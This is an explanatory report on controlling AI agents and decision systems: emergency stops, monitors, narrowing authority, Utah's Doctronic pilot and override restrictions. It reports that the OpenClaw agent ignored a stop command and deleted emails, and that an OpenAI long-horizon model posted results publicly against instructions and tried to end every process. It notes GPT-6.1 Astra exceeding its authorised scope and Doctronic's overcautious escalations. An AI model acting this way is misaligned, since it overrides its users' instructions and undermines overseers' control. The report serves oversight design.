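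*After settlement*, the money belongs to someone else. The manufacturer can ask for it back, and an honest supplier who received it by mistake will probably agree, but a fraudster won't. Tallam therefore classes an executed payment as "non-compensable" and would require approval before the agent sends it. Stopping the agent at this stage can still prevent the next payment to the same account.

How much harm a late stop prevents depends on how the harm builds up. If an agent does damage at a steady rate r and would otherwise continue until time T, a stop at time t prevents r(T − t). For example, if it is sending wrong payment reminders to 300 customers at ten a minute, a stop after 12 minutes spares 180 customers. A single irrevocable transfer does all its harm at once, so a stop even one second late prevents none of it.

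### Safe states and half-finished transactions

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain as long as necessary without causing further harm. Holding a payment comes close, since the only harm that grows is the interest. A robot arm holding a heavy part above a workbench is not in a safe state, because cutting the power might drop the part, so the arm has to lower it first. An emergency stop therefore has to specify both the action to stop and the state the system should end up in.

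For transactions with several steps, Tallam adopts a method called the *saga*, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Each step has a compensating step defined in advance. If the process stops after step k, the system carries out the compensating steps from k back to 1. In the invoice example, the compensation for topping up the payments account is a transfer back to the reserve account.

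Compensation may not fully restore the earlier state. Suppose one agent changes the supplier's account number, and a second agent pays an invoice to the new number before that change is rolled back. The rollback corrects the register but does not recover the money. Tallam lists such conflicts between agents as an open problem, along with actions that have no compensation, such as sending an email.

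An interruption is hardest to handle when nobody knows whether a step happened. If the connection fails after the agent has sent its instruction but before the bank confirms it, retrying could pay the supplier twice, but doing nothing could leave the invoice unpaid. If the bank supports *idempotency tokens*, which are unique identifiers for payments, the agent can retry with the same token and the bank will pay only once. Tallam proposes saving the token just before the agent sends the instruction, so that it survives an interruption.

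### When the control itself breaks down

A control that stops working *fails closed* if actions then wait, and *fails open* if they go through. Tallam's design fails closed by default. An action does not proceed if any check required beforehand reports a failure. For low-stakes actions, the design also allows some checks to finish after the action and trigger a rollback if they fail.

If a bank's fraud check goes offline just before the day's last payment run, letting ordinary payments through (failing open) may cost about as much as holding them until the next day. Suppose the average payment is 10,000 euros, and one in 5,000 is a fraud that the check would have stopped. Letting a payment through then has an expected cost of 2 euros, while holding it until the next day costs about 2.20 euros at 8% annual interest. Failing open becomes much more expensive if a fraudster can crash the check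 on purpose.

A check may also fail unnoticed if it freezes and keeps displaying its last "all clear". The payment system can guard against this by requiring a new clearance for each transfer and treating a missing response as a failure.

### Trading rules and Knight Capital

Trading firms faced these problems long before AI agents could make payments. In the EU, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The kill functionality does not reverse trades that have gone through.

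The American rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, concentrates on keeping bad orders out of the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises it as requiring brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The summary does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC still criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its system when it malfunctioned.

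Knight, a large American broker, used a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, a technician updating the router failed to copy the new code to one of its eight servers. On 1 August, incoming orders activated an old function on that server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. This was not an AI failure, because the router followed fixed rules, but an AI router would have been equally hard to stop.

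Knight had several chances to stop. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While technicians looked for the cause, Knight stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders.

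Stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million if the loss had grown evenly. It won't have, but the figure shows why a firm in this position should stop first and diagnose later. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this router. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's commentary, advises other brokers to consider whether their controls are adequate.

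After the orders stopped, Knight still owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others, so it could lose more whenever prices moved. A kill function would have cancelled the orders still waiting, but someone would still have had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back the ones Knight owed.

The SEC also pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The manufacturer could similarly compare the money leaving its bank account with the total of its approved invoices. If the payments exceed that total, the system can cut the agent's connection before anyone has found the cause.

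### How often people interrupt agents

Knight's staff were watching the screens but had no quick way to intervene. Users of coding agents usually have one, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they use it in Claude Code. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted around 9% of turns, and they also let the agent run without approvals more often.

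Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often but still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release.

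In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage isn't among the five most common reasons. The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how much people steer the agent, and it can't show what share of harmful actions they stop in time.

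Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and asked more often than people interrupted it. This is useful when the agent has a doubt that its user can't see. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the sessions, so the model helped assess its own behaviour.

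### An agent that ignored a stop command

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how she lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval before acting. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

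She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on. In a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host", meaning the computer it ran on.

All the accounts depend on Yue's posts, but they differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds of deleted emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. Yue thinks the cause was probably *context compaction*, in which an agent compresses its earlier conversation when it is running out of working memory. The compressed version apparently left out the instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*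 reports that she had also deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and had not worked out whether she had missed one.

Yue's messages from her phone could stop the agent only if it read and obeyed them. Ending its processes worked because it didn't require the agent's cooperation. A remote stop would be more reliable if it had the mail provider cut off the agent's access to the mailbox. The agent's weeks of good behaviour in the test inbox were weak evidence, since that inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction. Anyone who relies on a stop command should test it while the agent is working on a task of realistic size.

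### OpenAI's pause and partial restart

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a pause that affected a whole system. OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods and had allowed its staff limited use of it. The company paused that use after the model took several unwanted actions.

OpenAI could not reverse the effects of one of those actions. It had told the model to report its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model also posted them on the public page of a contest for training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. Publishing information is like settling a payment, because even a fast response afterwards comes too late to undo it.

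Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity, but it gives no rates.

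One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, so it did no damage, but a working control would have stopped it anyway. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account and covers a short period of limited use.

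### The cost of stopping too often

OpenAI made its first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to cut unnecessary interruptions. This tuning matters because false alarms add up quickly over long tasks. If an agent takes 100 actions per run and a monitor wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, about 87% of harmless runs will be stopped at least once, assuming the errors are independent. Each stop delays the task, and if the task can't resume from where it stopped, the work done so far is lost. Saving the agent's state avoids some of that loss, but Tallam notes that this takes more storage and processing as the agent's working memory grows.

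Restarting can introduce new mistakes. Suppose the payment system holds the supplier invoice on Friday, and a clerk pays it by hand on Monday morning. If the agent then resumes with Friday's information, it will pay the supplier again. If an agent resumes from a compressed history, that history might also omit a limit the agent was given, as apparently happened with Yue's. Even a purpose-built recovery process can fail. In the simulations by Qin and colleagues, recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time.

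Anthropic uses its data to argue against requiring people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ensure that people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if regulators accept this argument, but the approval fatigue among its users supports its case against approving every action. Its case for relying on monitoring and intervention is harder to accept without evidence on how many harmful actions people stop in time.

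These objections are strongest against interrupting every action. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the monitor in the earlier example checked only those actions, it would needlessly stop fewer than 2% of harmless runs. The 0.8% figure relies on Claude's own classification, and almost half the sampled actions were software work, so it is weak evidence about a payment agent, whose completed transfers may all be irreversible. Reversible actions can also do a lot of harm in large numbers, which a limit on actions per hour could catch.

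The manufacturer can reduce the disruption further by holding only the doubtful transfer while the agent continues with other invoices. When the hold ends, the payment system should check again that the invoice is still unpaid, the account number is still correct and the approval still covers the amount. If any of these has changed, it should treat the payment as a new proposal.

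## Narrowing authority: letting work continue within smaller limits

Holding one doubtful transfer leaves the agent free to send all the others. That is too lenient if the agent itself is in doubt, for example after it has proposed three payments to unregistered accounts within an hour. Cutting its connection to the bank would be safe, but clerks would have to process every invoice by hand. The manufacturer could instead let the agent keep reading invoices and preparing payments, and have a clerk send them.

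*Narrowing authority* means reducing what an AI system or its user may decide or do, while work continues within those limits. Tallam counts it among the six interruption primitives, although it doesn't halt the work as an interruption in the stricter sense would.

Narrowing also differs from a standing limit, such as "Agents may never send more than 50,000 euros", which stays the same whatever happens. The manufacturer's rule on daily totals narrows authority because, once the day's total would pass 25,000 euros, an agent that could pay a supplier in the morning may only prepare payments to that supplier.

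### What can shrink

| What shrinks | The supplier payment | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Types of action | The agent may pay suppliers but not add new ones | The model may handle renewals of credit but not new loans |
| Amount | 5,000 euros per payment instead of 20,000 | Automatic approval up to 3,000 euros instead of 8,000 |
| Data | The agent can open invoices but not contracts | The model uses the bank's own records but not uploaded statements |
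| Recipients | Only accounts that have been in the register for a year | Only existing customers |
| Duration | The permission ends tonight instead of at the end of the month | The model may decide until Friday, when someone checks its results |
| Acting or recommending | The agent prepares the payment and a clerk sends it | The model gives an estimate and an officer decides |

The limit has to fit the problem. If the loan model has started to misread uploaded bank statements, a lower ceiling on loan amounts would only confine the mistakes to people who want small loans. Excluding the statements would remove the cause, but applicants from other banks would then have to go to an officer.

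Limits on amounts and recipients also need software that reads the content of each request. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payment system doesn't determine which payments it may make.

### Authority passed down a chain

Suppose the accounts manager asks a planning agent to clear the month's invoices, and the planning agent hands each payment to a payment agent. Tallam proposes that the payment agent's effective authority should be the intersection of what everyone in the chain holds, counting only permissions that have not expired. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the three sets of current permissions, then

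A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃.

| Permission | Manager (C₁) | Planning agent (C₂) | Payment agent (C₃) | Effective (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the supplier register | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The payment agent's login would let it edit the supplier register, perhaps because someone set it up for another job. It still can't edit the register here, because the planning agent didn't have that power to pass on. The smallest payment limit also applies. If the three limits are 50,000, 25,000 and 20,000 euros, the payment agent can send up to 20,000, which is enough for the 18,400-euro invoice.

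When the planning agent hands over its third invoice with an unregistered account, a rule removes "send payments" from C₂. The effective set shrinks to reading invoices and preparing payments, although nobody has changed the payment agent's login. The payment agent can still match the invoice with the order and fill in the transfer, but a clerk has to send it.

Removing a permission from any one set removes it from the whole chain, but restoring it requires every set to contain it again. This is useful in an emergency because whoever notices the problem can act without finding the others. It can be a nuisance later if a permission is still missing because of one removal that everybody has forgotten.

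The intersection also guards against the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few rights persuades a program to misuse its greater ones. For example, a warehouse worker who may read invoices but not pay them might ask the payment agent to send money. Because the worker is at the head of the chain, the effective set does not include permission to send it. The intersection limits what a deceived agent can do, but it does not make the agent harder to deceive. A forged invoice that arrives during the manager's own task could still be paid, since all three members of that chain may send payments.

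### A bank and its customer's agent

A bank that receives an instruction from a customer's agent usually can't see how the instruction came about, so it has little basis for granting the agent partial permission. According to the Business Times opinion piece *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, some large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citi, have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to accounts to buy time until access can be made secure.

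On 19 November 2026 MAS announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol meant to give banks more information about agents. According to The Straits Times, a bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set the terms and scope for that agent, for instance by letting it read balances but not make payments.

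MAS also plans a test environment in which agents manage companies' cash. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. The agent's authority is again the intersection of the limits, this time set by two organizations. If the manufacturer allows its agent 20,000 euros per payment and the bank allows an unfamiliar agent 10,000, a person has to send the 18,400-euro payment.

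MAS and the industry still have to develop the protocol, so there are no results to judge it by. How well it works will depend largely on who vouches for an agent's reliability, because the company that sells the agent has an interest in a good rating. A mandate also records only what the customer allowed and doesn't ensure that the agent keeps to it.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

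OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Those tests don't show how often a manufacturer's own agent would exceed its scope. But if a leading developer couldn't get a new model to respect its scope reliably, an instruction in a prompt is a poor way to enforce a payment limit.

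Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs outside limits, because alignment concerns the model, whereas the authority the agent should have depends on where an organisation uses it. The manufacturer's ceiling of 20,000 euros, for example, depends on its cash, suppliers and insurance, and may change next week. They consider checks inside the agent's own program the weakest kind, because a single fault can disable both the agent's judgement and the check, and the same team changes both under the same deadlines.

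An outside limit must also take effect quickly. If the agent carries a credential that stays valid for 15 minutes and sends two payments a minute, it could send 30 more after the manufacturer has withdrawn its permission. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the system checks before every action whether someone has stopped the agent, so a withdrawal applies to the next payment. The check delays each action, and the system refuses all actions when the checking service is down. Oswal and Cadeddu have most of the design running in private pilots but report no measured outcomes.

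### Small actions that add up

A limit of 20,000 euros per payment does not stop an agent from sending 36,800 euros as two payments of 18,400. The agent needn't be trying to evade anything, since the supplier may simply have sent two invoices. To limit the result, the payment system has to keep a total, and let a payment of x euros through only if

x + (amount already sent to that supplier in the past 24 hours) ≤ 25,000.

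Whether this works depends on how the system keeps the total. A total that resets at midnight would allow 25,000 euros at 23:55 and another 25,000 ten minutes later, so a rolling 24 hours is safer than a calendar day. The system should keep one total per supplier, not per agent, or two agents could each spend the full amount. It should also reserve the money as soon as it approves a payment, because two requests arriving at the same instant would otherwise both be checked against a total that includes neither. As Tallam notes, ordinary authorisation software checks each request independently, so someone has to add a way to track the total.

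Totals don't help when the actions are of different kinds, such as reading confidential material and then emailing someone outside the company. In Tallam's design, an agent that reads the material loses its permission to send anything out for the rest of the session. The manufacturer could likewise let an agent correct a supplier's account number but suspend its permission to pay that supplier until a clerk confirms the change.

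Such rules catch only the combinations that somebody thought of. Their restrictions also accumulate, so an agent that opens many files in a long session may end up unable to do much. Starting a new session would restore its permissions by erasing the history that justified removing them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is taking the opposite approach with prescriptions, starting with narrow authority and widening it in stages. In October 2025, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and the prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. Finally, it either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

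The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What the AI may do | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Recommend a renewal | Review every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
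| 2 | The next 1,000 | Issue the renewal | Review every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Issue the renewal | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some limits hold in every phase. The AI may not start or change a treatment, it may not renew controlled substances, and it may renew only drugs on an approved list. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew one drug before seeing a clinician again, and the identity check stops anyone from getting extra renewals by opening several accounts.

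Press accounts give other thresholds. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample as early as the second phase. The signed text is the better source, though the state can amend it in writing. The difference is large because the list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug.

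According to the Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the system must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before the second phase begins. The agreement lists ways to measure safety, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. An auditor could therefore count the patients but couldn't determine whether the system qualified for the next phase.

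Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. The second physician apparently saw only cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

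Even at 97%, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would end in a recommended renewal that neither physician accepted. In the second phase, such renewals would go to the pharmacy before a physician read them. That may be tolerable. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk in disputed cases "minor-to-moderate" or lower. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

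In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. That answers the objection only for the first phase, because the later phases allow the AI to authorise renewals independently, which is what worried the board. The state did narrow the pilot by shortening its drug list. Its slides record the removal of one drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

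As of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot shows how an organisation can limit an AI to recommendations while collecting data. Nobody has yet tested the relaxed phases, so the pilot doesn't show whether the data predict what will happen in them.

### Limits that nobody lifts

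Physicians judged that the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Each of these cases took up a patient's time and gave a doctor extra work. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. Those are the company's figures, and the state says it has no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. That approach is sensible in the first year but would be harder to defend after several years.

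Temporary limits can become permanent through neglect. If the manufacturer stops the agent from sending payments, clerks may get used to sending them, and months later nobody may remember the reason for the limit. By then the clerks may be approving 200 payments a day without checking them, or someone may have given the agent a clerk's login to save time.

A rule that narrows authority should also specify how to restore it. If the cause was a passing condition, such as a daily total, the system can restore the permission automatically when the condition ends. If the cause was suspicious behaviour, automatic restoration would let an attacker regain the permission by waiting. The treasurer should have to find out why the agent proposed payments to three unregistered accounts, run the same invoices through the corrected system, and then decide by a set date whether to restore the permission.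 If the date passes without a decision, the limit stays and the case goes to the finance director.

### What should justify widening

The number of test cases has to be large enough for the risk. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. Seeing no serious errors in 250 patients is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%, and seeing none in 1,250 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 cases with one. Whoever grants the authority should choose the acceptable rate before seeing the results, and compare it with the errors and delays of the process that the AI would replace.

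The cases must also resemble those the wider authority would cover. A thousand correct payments of 500 euros are weak evidence that a system can handle payments of 18,400, and a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that it can handle blood thinners, which are also on Utah's list. The record must also come from the same system. Doctronic's other co-founder said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the tuned system would no longer be the one whose recommendations physicians accepted 91% of the time.

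Because of automation bias, a reviewer's agreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is right if the reviewer has already seen its answer. Reviewers who decide before seeing the answer, and who don't work for the company, would give a better test. Utah has moved in this direction with a newer pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, HealthDay reports. Two other new pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients isn't enough.

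Evidence from honest patients doesn't show how the system would handle deliberate attacks, so those need separate evidence. According to the state's status page, outside testers hired to attack Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, and hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Those stops would matter much more in the second phase, when no physician reads the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

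Widening the authority also makes it harder to notice when it should be narrowed again. Suppose the third phase handles 2,000 renewals a month and two of them contain a serious error. A monthly sample of 10% would include one of these errors about once every five months. Pharmacists and patients might complain sooner. The state can impose new safeguards or end the pilot at any time, but the agreement sets no error rate that would return the pilot to an earlier phase.

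## Override restriction: when people may depart from the AI output

An organisation that limits an AI system to recommendations still has to decide how freely its staff may reject them. An *override* occurs when a person replaces an AI output with a different decision. An *override restriction* limits who may override an output, on what grounds, how often or with whose approval.

### Overriding the output and bypassing the control

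A *bypass* skips the control itself, while an override departs from the AI's output. The loan officer who approves the applicant at 91% overrides the model. The clerk who releases the 18,400 euros without phoning the supplier bypasses a control, even though she agrees with the agent's proposal to pay.

Rejecting an AI output and skipping a control need different rules. The bank may employ the officer specifically to reject bad outputs. But a control that staff may skip whenever they feel sure offers no protection when they are confidently wrong. The manufacturer could therefore let the treasury supervisor pay, refuse or correct the payment after the phone call, but not skip the call. It should also count rejected outputs and skipped calls separately. If the log records both as "overrides", a rise could mean either that the agent has got worse or that people have stopped phoning suppliers.

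Some bypasses are necessary, for example when the supplier register goes offline on payday and the payment system holds everything, including wages. The organisation should decide in advance who may use an emergency bypass, for which payments and for how long. The bypass should keep whatever checks still work, for instance by releasing wages only to last month's accounts and up to last month's amounts. It should expire automatically and alert a second person, who checks the released payments the next day.

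Staff should bypass the control only when it is unavailable or when waiting would do serious harm. Being sure that an invoice is genuine does not justify a bypass, since a phone call could confirm it. If staff use the bypass every week, either the control holds too many payments or people are using the bypass as a shortcut.

### Five ways to restrict overrides

| Restriction | The officer who wants to approve at 91% | What can go wrong |
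|---|---|---|
| Required reasons | Must write down why the model is wrong about this applicant | Officers paste in a stock sentence, or give up |
| Permitted grounds | May approve only for a listed reason, such as income the model can't read | The list leaves out a good reason |
| Second approval | Needs the credit manager's agreement | The manager refuses, or agrees, out of habit |
| Cap | May depart from the model in at most 5% of files | A deserving applicant arrives after the allowance has run out |
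| Ban | Must refuse | All of the model's mistakes stand |

Even without a formal restriction on overrides, a recommendation makes one answer easier to give than the other. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows one is easier to defend if the case goes badly. A bank that also requires written justification for overrides adds to this pressure.

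A cap on overrides blocks some good ones even if the caseworker uses the allowance perfectly, because an override used now is unavailable for a later case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T cases. The best policy is to override only if the gain exceeds the value of keeping that override for later. Suppose two cases and one override remain, and overriding would gain nothing in half the files and 600 euros on average in the other half. Keeping the override for the last case is then worth 300 euros on average, so the caseworker should leave a mistake in the first file alone if correcting it would gain less than that.

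In the model, how often the caseworker overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. She should save her overrides if a few cases offer very large gains, and use them early if most gains are similar.

Pokharel and his co-authors compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, and they rose when transitional housing places opened up. The researchers had to infer the default rule from past assignments and warn that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the calendar pattern. The caseworkers had no formal quota, but if a quota produced the same pattern, a household's chance of an exception would depend partly on the day it asked for help.

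### Whether overrides are worse than the outputs they replace

The argument for restricting overrides has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Overrides are on average less accurate than the outputs they replace.
2. The people who override cannot tell which of their overrides are good.
3. Fewer overrides will therefore mean better decisions.

The second premise matters because, if people could tell, the organisation could simply ask them to make only the good ones.

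Hiring offers some of the best evidence on average accuracy. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant from the same pool went unhired. The exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the most that were possible in that pool. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people, with an average exception rate of 22%.

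The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time.

To check whether those managers had faced unusually weak green applicants, the economists looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. If managers had good private reasons for their exceptions, the people they chose first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. In productivity data, available for about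 a quarter of hires, the economists found no sign that the exceptions made up for shorter stays by working faster.

The economists had no data on job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green had declined would look like an exception. The result still held in pools with enough greens to fill every job. The economists also didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. They warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled work, and that limiting it could demoralise people. For simple, individual jobs, the evidence that overrides were worse on average is still fairly strong.

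### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hoffman and colleagues could make their comparison only because firms later hired some applicants they had passed over. Most organisations see outcomes only for the option they chose, which is called the *selective-labels problem*.

A bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approves. It can therefore use its records to check an officer's decision to override the model and approve an applicant, but not her decision to override the model and refuse one.

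The results of lenient overrides can mislead too. Suppose a bank's cutoff for approving a loan is a 93% chance of repayment, and the model gives a group of applicants an average chance of 85%. Officers approve some of them anyway, and 94% of those repay. The officers chose well, since these loans meet the cutoff. But if 97% of ordinary borrowers repay, a manager who compares the two groups will wrongly conclude that overrides lose money.

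It is also hard to tell whether overrides improve bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The study counted missing a court date or being arrested again as misconduct. A detained defendant can do neither, so nobody knows whether detaining him was necessary. Depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants are assumed to have been likely to commit misconduct if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

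The economists narrowed this range by using the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants on average. The method had three steps:

1. For all defendants at or below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people that judge released.
2. They fitted a line through the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone in that group. For all defendants together, the answer was 14.7%.
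3. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The last step keeps the comparison fair, because a judge who prefers to release more people is not necessarily worse at predicting who will misbehave.

Judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The estimates extrapolate beyond most of the data, but not far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. A more cautious analysis found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Other legitimate goals are unlikely to explain the result, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of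 misconduct, and the result barely changed when the economists gave more weight to serious offences.

### Whether people know when they are right

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. That is only about six people, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the differences among judges. When Angelova and her co-authors split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise.

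Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes the evidence for this as suggestive and notes that 62 judges is a small sample. The worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone else's release had ended in an arrest for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly.

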